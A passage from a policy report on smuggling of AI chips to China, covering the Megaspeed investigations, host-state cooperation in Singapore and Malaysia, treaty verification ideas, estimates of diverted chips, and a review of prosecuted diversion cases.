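| Totals for trade and stock from all three | 5,000 entered B and did not reach C | Which chips and companies, and whether anything is wrong |
| Shipment records from all three, with visits in B | 3,800 are missing and South had them last | Where they went next |
| Shipment records from A and C only | A gap of 5,000 if the papers name C, none if they name B | Everything that happened in B |

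### The Megaspeed investigations

The route in the Megaspeed case was similar. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, explains that companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then left Malaysia, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. The companies' declarations could not settle this, so the police asked the United States and the destination countries for information.

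By Singapore's account, its police got little help from Washington. They particularly wanted records about Super Micro, which had supplied servers and was cooperating only to a limited extent. They raised this with US authorities in July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September. In November 2026 the ministry still described the help as limited. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said of the information, "Not all of it was forthcoming" (Wong, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

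The two governments had also started their investigations separately. The US Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). Singapore started its own inquiry in February 2025 and says it first learned of the American interest about four months later, on 24 June, when BIS carried out a post-shipment verification at the company.

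Singapore's account may leave out good reasons for American caution. For example, US prosecutors may have been protecting their case against three men linked to Super Micro, whom they charged in March 2026. It is also unclear whether more records would have led to charges in Singapore. Police there concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offences over the declarations. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

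Even so, the case is strong evidence against the premise that states share enough information to reveal mismatches. The governments were friendly and interested in the same company, yet one had to ask repeatedly for records that a routine exchange would have delivered automatically. States would also send routine notices before anyone was a suspect, so prosecutors would have less reason to withhold them.

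### What Singapore and Malaysia are prepared to do

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute false statements to suppliers and officials. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud in the purchase of servers. A company that said its servers were staying in Malaysia may have broken Singaporean law if they did not, so Singaporean investigators have a reason to compare records regardless of American policy.

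Singapore's prime minister has said that the country is working with the United States on information sharing and on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". He called the work complex because Singapore does not know where all the chips end up. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* that senior officials from both countries discussed the matter in Washington in mid-November and agreed to keep talking. Neither government has published the terms of a mechanism, so it could be a regular exchange of shipment records or just a quicker way to make requests.

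Malaysia has gone further in supporting the American rules. Two days after Washington announced them, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply, AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports. After the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 23 November, Malaysia ordered the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to host the seven companies, lease them capacity or do business with them. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that Malaysian authorities are also reviewing whether anyone re-exported chips in breach of Malaysian law.

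Malaysia could act quickly on the Entity List because the list is public, but it has no such list of ordinary chip buyers. On 1 December Johari told parliament that the authorities could hardly enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of importers. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) adds that Malaysia would use the names to track shipments in a public registry.

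This request comes from the host state, whereas usually the exporting state asks the host for information. Washington may not have a complete list either, since its export filings leave out servers shipped directly from Taiwan. The November licensing rule should improve the records for new deliveries. For chips already in the country, Malaysia would probably have to question its own operators, then compare their answers with US and Taiwanese records.

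Malaysia's cooperation has a political limit. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December that he accepted an American condition that US companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States. He would not accept any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His remarks concerned factories, not data-centre records, so they do not rule out an exchange of records. But a government that defends Chinese investment this firmly is more likely to accept reporting duties for every operator than a scheme that singles out Chinese-owned ones.

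### The American threat of penalties

Washington is also using pressure. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists measures it may take against countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new licensing requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. It may also put the foreign companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving exports.

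Host states have a lot to lose if their supply of chips is cut off. Malaysia has attracted almost $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne, and those data centres are worth far less without chips. That risk probably helps explain why Malaysia instructed its operators so quickly.

It could also work against an exchange, however. When officials in state B discover that 3,800 chips are missing, they are doing what the exchange is for, but they are also producing evidence that their country is a smuggling route. If they expect penalties, they may prefer not to look, or may accept South's explanation without visiting its warehouse. The United States could reduce this problem by promising not to treat a prompt report as a sign that the government tolerates evasion, and reserving penalties for governments that conceal mismatches or refuse to investigate them.

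Rewarding countries for sharing records might work even better. Singapore has asked for "trusted access" to chips, and BIS could offer faster licences to buyers in countries that share complete records. This would also address the fear that joining the exchange will drive business to neighbouring countries that ask buyers fewer questions.

### What allies can require by law

Governments can exchange only the records they have, and a licence requirement is one of the simplest ways to create them. CSIS found that US allies can generally put AI chips on their national control lists without Wassenaar's agreement. If Japan did so, its officials would have a file on each chip export they licensed.

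These powers mostly stop at the border. No ally has a real equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule, so a German licence requirement could cover chips leaving Germany but not chips made in Taiwan with German technology. In 2019, for example, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which the controls did not cover. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so Taiwanese records would be more useful to an exchange than those of almost any European country.

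Taiwan is better equipped than most allies. CSIS calls it a partial exception among them because some of its controls on advanced chips apply to China as a whole. It can also restrict particular end users, and separate regulations limit what its companies and citizens may do for the Chinese chip industry. But few governments have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so customs or trade agencies might have to sign the arrangements for exchanging records.

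Allies may also lack legal grounds to act on a mismatch. Suppose German officials find that 500 chips went to a Chinese-owned company instead of the university named in the paperwork. That could violate American rules without violating a German control. CSIS reports that the European Union and its members have no general end-user controls like the Entity List and must use sanctions to restrict a named company. Japan has an end-user list, but it covers weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Germany could still tell BIS what it had found, so there is reason to share information even when the country that finds a mismatch can do little about it under its own law.

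Coordination is weak partly because governments lack legal powers, but CSIS puts as much weight on their capacity and willingness to enforce controls. Delays in applying controls can give buyers time to stock up. The Netherlands and Japan both announced restrictions on chipmaking equipment in March 2023, but Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese imports of such equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. A reporting duty for AI chips announced half a year ahead would likewise give anyone with unexplained stock time to move it.

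### Smaller groups of states

Because Wassenaar decisions need Russia's consent, the United States has turned to smaller arrangements, such as the reported deal with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment and the looser "Wassenaar minus one" effort. These align which goods countries control, but they do not oblige countries to tell each other who bought those goods.

A group for tracking chips could be smaller than the Wassenaar Arrangement and would need different members. The United States and Taiwan have records of how chips are designed and made, while Singapore, Malaysia and their neighbours have records of the chips that pass through or are hosted there. With Japan and Thailand included, six governments could cover much of the route through Asia.

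A single agreement with a common format would avoid the problems of separate bilateral deals. Six governments can form 15 pairs, and each pair's deal might use its own forms and deadlines. If state A had a deal with state B, and B had one with state C, A still could not see C's records unless B was allowed to pass them on.

Some governments seem open to cooperating in small groups. The Straits Times describes Malaysia as working with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling. Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has argued that countries should try what "a coalition of the willing" can achieve, though she was discussing the reporting of AI safety incidents rather than chips.

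States that trade heavily with China could face retaliation for joining. CSIS recounts that when the Netherlands moved closer to the American position, China's ambassador warned that this would "not be without consequences". China also has an equivalent of the Entity List and the legal authority to apply export controls beyond its borders, so it could take measures against Malaysian companies if Malaysia shared records. Washington could also punish Malaysia for not sharing them.

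### A treaty that includes China

All these arrangements aim to keep some chips out of China. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, instead consider how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit AI development. Verification would begin with locating the chips. Each side would declare its stock, and international inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that they stayed in their data centres. Chips made later could report their own locations.

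Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a country could avoid building anything conspicuous. The chip supply chain, in contrast, depends on very few companies at some stages. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the latest lithography machines, which are needed to make them.

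Monitoring production allows a simpler calculation than comparing export records. Suppose the monitored factories finish a million AI chips in a year. By the end of that year, data centres in the member states have declared 930,000 of them, 40,000 are in transit or storage, and operators have scrapped 10,000. The remaining 20,000 are missing, even if the shipping records show no discrepancy. This method also covers chips that never cross a border, including those China makes for its own use, which an exchange of records among exporters would miss. Chips sold before monitoring began would need separate declarations and inspections.

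#### Why a member has different incentives

China has no reason to contribute to an exchange among exporters. Its companies benefit from chips that get past export controls, and accurate Chinese customs records would help the United States find gaps in those controls. Under a treaty, China would accept limits in return for American limits, so it would want to see American records and would have to supply its own to get them. It would also benefit from being able to prove its compliance, because the United States might abandon the agreement if it suspected cheating.

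Governments could add a commercial incentive by allowing AI chip sales only to treaty members. Countries that now face American export controls could then obtain chips by accepting monitoring, which would give China a much stronger reason to take part than today's exchange could.

But membership also makes cheating more serious. A smuggler wants a profit and may give up if the risk gets too high. A state that believes its security depends on AI can spend billions on deception, order its customs service to falsify records and use its intelligence agencies to extract the secret keys that chips use to prove their location. Scher and Thiergart plan for such states, so their checks must be much stronger than those a government needs to make smuggling expensive. They also consider sites with around 5,000 chips potentially important, since several could be used together for one large training run.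 A treaty might therefore require finding the 3,800 chips missing in state B, even if an export control agency could accept the loss.

The United States would have to accept obligations too. BIS now inspects foreign buyers, but no foreign agency inspects American ones. Under a treaty, international inspectors, perhaps including Chinese nationals, would count chips in data centres in Virginia and Texas. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for cooperation, and without it neither the United States nor China is likely to admit inspectors.

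Scher and Thiergart observe that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, which could make a later treaty easier because fewer governments would need to take part. The controls could also make a treaty harder by encouraging China to build a separate supply chain that outsiders would find difficult to monitor.

A treaty that limits training would need more than records of where chips are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would check the notice before granting access. Such a system would have to cover many countries, because developers could otherwise rent chips in countries outside it.

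### Sovereignty and one-sided disclosure

Chinese scholars have objected to American monitoring on grounds that many host states would recognise. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) examines a BIS proposal that the press reported in March 2026. According to the paper, buyers of more than 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips would probably have needed prior US approval, and host governments would have had to provide security assurances for projects above 200,000 chips. The US government withdrew the proposal within days.

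The researchers call this kind of review largely one-way. A buyer might have to disclose its business model, the customers renting its computing power and even the design of its AI models, and American officials might inspect its servers and operating logs. In the researchers' view, a data centre in Europe or South-East Asia would increasingly resemble a US "enclave" on another country's soil. They expect that operators could lose their chips if they withhold customer information and lose customers if they disclose it.

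This is an academic commentary on a leaked draft, not official Chinese policy, and some of its predictions go beyond anything the United States has adopted. Its complaint about one-way disclosure is still valid, because the November rule requires data centres to investigate their customers' ownership, while Malaysia has to ask Washington who is importing chips into Malaysia.

Host states could inspect the sites themselves and send the results to the exchange. In an exchange between the United States and Malaysia, American officials would not need access to the Malaysian sites, and Malaysia would receive departure records at the same time as the United States received arrival records. The exporting state would have to trust the local inspectors. Occasional joint visits to randomly chosen sites would help build that trust, as would publishing how often each government's findings were later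 confirmed.

Even with mutual disclosure, the United States would have more power than a host state, because it could still decide who gets NVIDIA's chips and the host state could not retaliate in kind. An exchange helps whoever writes the rules enforce them, so governments that consider those rules unfair have reason to demand some influence over them before joining.

### Trade secrets and intelligence

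An exchange would raise the same secrecy concerns as a chip registry, and more governments would hold the data. Military planners could use it to estimate another country's AI capacity or to choose targets for sabotage. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this a "transparency-security tradeoff" and warns that even basic facts about location or capacity can reveal more sensitive ones. Malaysia's idea of a public registry would be especially hard to reconcile with these concerns unless it left out quantities and addresses.

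Tiered access would limit the damage from leaked or misused records. All members could see half-yearly totals for each country. The states on a shipment's route could see its chip model, quantity and consignee, but only the host state and a small secretariat could see the installation address. An investigator in another state would have to explain why they needed a particular record, and the secretariat would log the request.

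The secretariat could compare serial numbers without being able to read them. Before sending a number, each state would convert it into a code using a secret key that the members shared but the secretariat did not have. The same serial number would always produce the same code, so the secretariat could see that A's list contained 3,800 codes that appeared nowhere else. It would then alert A, B and C, which could identify the chips. Serial numbers follow patterns, so if the codes were made without a secret key, someone who stole them could try every plausible number until one matched.

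This method protects serial numbers but not the other fields, and any member could leak the key. A group with a hostile member would have worse problems, as Wassenaar has with Russia. For a treaty between rivals, the Board suggests more elaborate arrangements, such as neutral data centres that the parties build and secure together. The parties could run agreed software there to compare records that neither wanted to show the other.

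A neutral secretariat would also make the exchange look less like an arm of BIS. It would need more authority than Wassenaar's secretariat has. At a minimum, it should be able to demand overdue records and tell the other members when a state refuses to provide them. Choosing its staff would be contentious, since the United States would supply much of the data and might not want foreign officials to handle it.

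### Unequal capacity

The duties in the table would be harder for some states than for others. Singapore has a sophisticated customs service, whereas a country that has just attracted its first large data centre may have only a few officials who understand the goods. Mistakes in one state's records would create work for every state in the exchange. If clerks in B mistyped 2% of the 8,000 serial numbers, the comparison would show 160 chips as missing at B and 160 unknown chips as having arrived there.

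Barcode scans and electronic lists from the manufacturer would prevent most of these errors, and richer members could pay for the equipment. The exchange could also give new members longer deadlines and ask them for records of arrivals and departures before asking for records of every later sale. For a while, though, a country with poor records would look much like one protecting smugglers, and the states applying penalties would need to send people to find out which it was.

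## How many chips were diverted and how the cases came to light

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China, but researchers have estimated the number from indictments, news reports and online advertisements. The known cases also give some idea of which premises of the argument for monitoring fail in practice.

### How researchers estimate the total

In the CNAS working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. They modelled two routes. In one, dozens of small sellers obtain chips through shell companies in other countries. In the other, companies with real data centres abroad place large orders and send some of the chips to China. They assumed that 38 to 150 small sellers were active, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. Reporters had found about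 70 sellers advertising controlled chips, and the sales volumes came from news reports of individual orders.

Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives fewer than 8,000 chips a year (38 × 17 × 12), and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Grunewald and Fist ran simulations that drew many random combinations from the ranges. Such extremes are rare in this method, but their result still ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. In October 2023 they had given even odds that smuggling in 2024 would exceed 12,500 chips. They raised their estimate after reporters found brokers handling thousands of chips at a time.

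They also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single chips. Among sellers that gave their stock, those offering servers had about 1,200 chips on average and those offering single chips had about 400. If the other sellers had similar stocks, the total would be:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

Some listings were probably fake, and the largest deals would be unlikely to appear on a public website. The search is therefore better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

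*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) combines two estimates of the number of chips diverted up to the end of 2025. The first multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by sales per seller, much as Grunewald and Fist had done. The second adds up the chips publicly alleged to have been diverted or gone missing, discounts the total for errors, and divides it by the share of smuggling that Epoch AI thought investigators and journalists had found. Epoch AI put that share at about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%.

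The estimated total depends heavily on the share of smuggling that has been detected. If the known cases involved chips equal in computing power to 150,000 H100s, and investigators and journalists had found 80% of all smuggling, the total would be 187,500 H100 equivalents. It would be 600,000 if they had found 25%, and 1.5 million if they had found 10%. Epoch AI chose its central figure partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25% and 33%. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

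Before any discount, the allegations total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for 252,000 of them, or 89%. Most of the Super Micro allegations are still awaiting trial, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

### Comparing the figures

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed, based on 8-bit operations. Epoch AI counts an A100, an older chip, as about a third of an H100. It counts a B200, from the Blackwell generation, as about two and a half H100s. An estimate in chips can therefore be well above or below the same estimate in H100-equivalents.

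ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses the same unit in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Its analyst Aqib Zakaria extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compared the results, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
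| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Over the two years, Epoch AI's estimate is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips and 47% higher in computing power. The gap is wider in computing power because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The ranges overlap almost completely, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both estimates draw on CNAS. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS assumptions about Chinese sellers.

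In CSET's interview about its report on tracking AI chips, Tavenner cites "one estimate" that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. This could come from either of two figures in the table, Epoch AI's 466,000 chips or ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's is more likely, because Tavenner is counting chips and the CSET researcher she interviewed names Epoch AI and CNAS as the groups that have modelled the total. If Epoch AI is the source, the estimate's range is about 211,000 to 1.1 million chips.

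Epoch AI's median estimate for diverted chips would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. It equals about 10.4 billion TPP (total processing performance), or 870 times the threshold in the new American rule on remote access.

#### Rented chips and chips owned abroad

All these estimates cover only chips that physically ended up in China. They leave out chips that Chinese developers rent in Malaysia and chips that Chinese companies' subsidiaries own and keep there. One person in the supply chain estimated that Chinese-owned companies bought hundreds of thousands of chips abroad in the year after May 2025, so these purchases could be as large as the smuggled total.

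Public debate often fails to distinguish between these groups. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in December 2026, the chairman, Senator Tim Scott, mentioned smuggling, intermediaries and remote access in one sentence (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Quartz (2026) reports an allegation by Culper Research, a short-selling firm that profits if NVIDIA's shares fall, that demand from China still accounted for more than 20% of NVIDIA's revenue from computing products in fiscal year 2026. The firm cited both illegal diversion and South-East Asian intermediaries. Even if the percentage is right, it cannot be compared with a count of smuggled chips.

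#### Money, trade figures and electricity

According to Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips for $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each, and the H100s in two Singapore cases cost about $25,000 each. As a rough check, 466,000 chips would have cost between $12 billion and $16 billion at those prices.

In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade figures, as its page *Geopolitics of AI* reports. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of matching exports. The difference of $3.2 billion would buy between 94,000 and 128,000 chips, which is 20% to 27% of Epoch AI's estimate for all routes and therefore compatible with it. Selling the chips is legal in China, so importers there have less reason to disguise them than exporters do.

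Some of the difference may have innocent causes. Importing countries often record where goods were made, whereas exporting countries record where they sent them. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can therefore appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. Some of the servers may also have contained no AI chips. Only shipment records with chip models and serial numbers could establish how much of the difference came from diverted AI chips.

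Individual shipments are much harder to find in trade data. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the $3.2 billion. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the chips went to institutions with ties to the government and the defence industry.

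Analysts sometimes measure computing capacity by the electricity it uses. At 700 watts each, 466,000 chips would draw about 330 megawatts, or perhaps 650 with the rest of the servers and the cooling. On the same assumptions, the top of Epoch AI's range would need about 1.5 gigawatts. Blackwell chips draw more than 700 watts, so the true figures would be somewhat higher. Even so, an estimate that smugglers have supplied China with much more than 1.5 gigawatts probably exceeds Epoch AI's range or includes chips in other countries.

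### NVIDIA's changing account

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". His reason was that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, according to a Reuters report republished by Senator Jim Banks (2026). His point is fair for the largest systems, but most known cases involve single servers or loose chips.

The statement was hard to defend even then, because there was already evidence of diversion, though not proof. Singapore had arrested three people over the false destination given for $390 million worth of servers. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang had also known since 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips.

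On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. But in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed NVIDIA had sold no restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that NVIDIA had developed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect it.

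Huang also stood by his view of Megaspeed. In the exchange transcribed by Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, he said NVIDIA had visited the company's sites, compared the inventory with what it had shipped, and found no evidence to support the claims. Bloomberg's figures, which Epoch AI quotes, point the other way. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, and NVIDIA's inspectors catalogued equipment equal to about 86,000:

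136,000 imported − 86,000 catalogued = 50,000 unaccounted for

This count does not track chips that were transferred, retired or put in storage. The missing chips could have been in a warehouse or on their way to another site. NVIDIA and Bloomberg may also have started from different totals. Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed also bought from Aivres, a server company, and NVIDIA might not have counted those servers among its own shipments. Huang told the senators that NVIDIA was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the press and did not yet know them all.

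Huang said NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let NVIDIA staff inspect the inside of some of the boxes. The boxes were at a data centre, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). Huang is an interested witness. He acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, which he said began in late 2024, though he told senators that NVIDIA's business team had managed the Megaspeed account.

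Megaspeed promptly lost NVIDIA as a supplier because it refused an inspection. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports Bloomberg's finding that the imports nevertheless continued. Megaspeed was added to the Entity List seventeen months after NVIDIA stopped selling to it, and until then other sellers had no official public warning. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports that the Justice Department later took over the case but that there were no public charges as of 1 December.

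NVIDIA's CEO, Jensen Huang, has also argued that data centres built with smuggled chips will fail without the company's repairs and support (The Next Web, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*, 2026). Lack of support must make smuggled chips less reliable, but buyers have still paid a lot for them. One Chinese company reportedly spent $120 million on 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 each, about twice the $25,000 price in the Singapore cases.

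### The main cases

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts four American cases since November 2025, with eleven people charged and about $974 million in chips and servers. The total combines unlike amounts: $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China in the Super Micro case, $160 million of exports and attempted exports, $300 million in servers from a California reseller, and $3.89 million in payments to a Florida company. The $974 million is 6% to 8% of the $12 billion to $16 billion that the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would have cost.

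#### Operation Gatekeeper

The Justice Department announced this operation in December 2025. Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026) describes a network that had sent AI chips worth at least $160 million to mainland China and Hong Kong. Dennis adds that Hao Global, a Texas company run by Alan Hao Hsu, bought H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them abroad as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". According to Epoch AI, a plea deal lists 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Even at $50,000 each, those would be worth $89 million, so much of the $160 million must be other exports or attempted exports.

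In this case, the records were wrong from the first export filing. Comparing all such filings with Malaysian import records would not have shown BIS any AI chips, because the paperwork listed none. The American supplier knew what it had sold, but its sale to a Texas company required no export filing. To detect the diversion by comparing records, BIS would also need reports of large domestic sales, or a registry that tracked chips from the factory.

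#### Tampa and Los Angeles

In the oldest of the four cases, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a Tampa company named like an estate agency, exported 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and that the defendants used fake contracts and false paperwork. Agents stopped a further shipment of 50 H200s. Epoch AI counts the 400 chips as only 126 H100-equivalents, so the case adds little to the total. But it suggests that anyone checking the buyer had a good chance of noticing the problem, since an estate agency has no obvious use for data-centre chips.

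In the newest case, from October 2026, prosecutors allege that Greg Lui's California company, Earthmade Computer, shipped servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and that the servers then went on to China. They value the scheme at $300 million, of which $176 million moved by wire. The export to Malaysia could have been recorded accurately while the onward shipment went unreported. BIS could close that gap only with Malaysian records or a report from the Malaysian buyer.

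#### The Thailand front company

In March 2026 prosecutors charged two US citizens and a Chinese national with using a front company in Thailand to acquire controlled chips for China. Alvarez & Marsal give no value for the case. If the charges are right, the company on record was a real one in Thailand, but it was never going to use the chips. Thailand was not yet on the list of countries that need a licence, but requiring one would have helped only if somebody had looked into the applicant.

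#### Singapore

In early 2025, Singapore police arrested three men over servers that had gone from suppliers to Singapore companies and then to Malaysia. Grunewald and Fist value the servers at $390 million and say the men are suspected of misrepresenting the final destination. Epoch AI attributes $250 million of that amount, or about 10,000 chips, to a company called Aperia, and $140 million, or about 5,600 chips, to a man named Li Ming. Both work out to exactly $25,000 a chip, which suggests that Epoch AI calculated the chip counts from the dollar amounts and not from an actual count.

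The charges concern what the buyers told their suppliers, so a court can convict the buyers without establishing where the servers are now. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the investigation had begun with an anonymous tip.

#### A case known only from reporters

The sale of 2,400 H100s became public when The Information reported it, drawing on documents and interviews with smugglers. According to Grunewald and Fist's summary of the account, a broker set up a Malaysian company to hide the Chinese buyer, and the chips stayed in a rented Malaysian data centre for some weeks before going to China. Epoch AI notes that the order was large enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by NVIDIA. If the account is accurate, an inspector visiting during those weeks could have found every chip genuine and in its declared place without preventing the diversion.

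### Which premises failed

The table applies the six premises to these cases and to the two covered in more detail earlier. For cases without a conviction or guilty plea, the entries are based on the assumption that the allegations are true.

| Case and status | Value | False or missing information | Where the record broke | What exposed it | Premise that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper: guilty plea by Hao Global | $160 million, including attempts | Chips described as other goods | First export filing | Unclear | Every transfer enters a record |
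| Janford Realtor: US charges | $3.89 million in payments | Fake contracts | Sale to the named buyer | Unclear; agents stopped a later shipment | The record names the real user |
| Thailand front company: US charges | Not stated | Front company named as buyer | Sale to the front company | Unclear | The record names the real user |
| Earthmade: US charges | $300 million | False buyer | Onward shipment from Malaysia | Unclear | Every transfer enters a record; the record names the real user |
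| Singapore servers: Singapore charges | $390 million | False final destination | After delivery to Malaysia | Anonymous tip | The record names the real user |
| Super Micro: US charges, one guilty plea | $510 million allegedly sent to China | Intermediary named as end user | Onward shipment by the intermediary | Unclear; BIS stopped shipments before the indictment | The record names the real user; a visit can confirm it |
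| Megaspeed: Entity List, no public charges | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Affiliates and later movements unknown | After import | Blocked inspection and journalists' import figures | States share enough; a mismatch has consequences |
| Malaysian shell company: news report | $120 million | Shell company named as buyer | After NVIDIA's inspection | Reporters' interviews | The record names the real user; visits are frequent enough |

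Most of the cases in the table involve a false or hidden buyer. Setting up a company is cheap, and a seller who wants the sale has a reason to believe the buyer is genuine. Falsely describing the goods is riskier, because a customs officer who opens the crate can see that it contains an H100 server instead of the declared adapter. Better checks on buyers would therefore address more of the known cases than better descriptions on export filings, although the approval of New Matrix suggests that official vetting can also miss obvious warning signs.

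The table probably understates failures to share information. When two governments' records disagree and nobody compares them, there is usually no case to prosecute. Megaspeed is an exception because journalists compared the imports with the inspection results.

#### The first leads

Tavenner's interview lists the sources BIS uses to find diversion: trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' reports of their own violations, and end-use checks. It is often unclear which of these started a particular case, because prosecutors don't have to explain how they first heard of a crime and may need to protect an informant. This makes it hard to judge whether BIS should spend any extra money on inspectors, data analysts or rewards for tips.

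There is a good case for rewarding whistleblowers. Smugglers need brokers, warehouse staff and accountants, any of whom may know more than an inspector could learn in a day. Grunewald and Fist recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. Its programme had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Foreigners could claim rewards too, which matters because most of the people who handle diverted chips work outside the United States. But large rewards attract false accusations, which BIS would need staff to sort out.

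Inspections have a weaker record of producing first leads. None of the cases in the table clearly began with a government visit, perhaps partly because few such visits concerned AI chips. A buyer's refusal to be inspected can still be revealing, as it was for NVIDIA at Megaspeed. Inspectors may be more useful for testing suspicions raised elsewhere.

#### Why the cases cannot give a detection rate

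Prosecutors can charge only the people they find, so the known cases overrepresent schemes that are easy to detect, which are probably the larger ones.

Suppose smugglers run 10 large schemes that move 20,000 chips each and 500 small ones that move 200 each, for a total of 300,000 chips. If investigators find half of the large schemes and one in twenty of the small ones, they will know about 5 large schemes and 25 small ones, which together moved 105,000 chips, or 35% of the total.

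Now suppose there are only 5 large schemes but 5,000 small ones, moving 1.1 million chips in total. If investigators find every large scheme but only one in 200 of the small ones, they will again know about 5 large schemes, 25 small ones and 105,000 chips. Their files will look the same as before, although they have detected less than 10% of the smuggled chips.

Officials could not learn which situation they were in from more prosecutions of the same kind. Random inspections would give BIS a more representative sample of the companies in its records, but would not cover companies missing from them.
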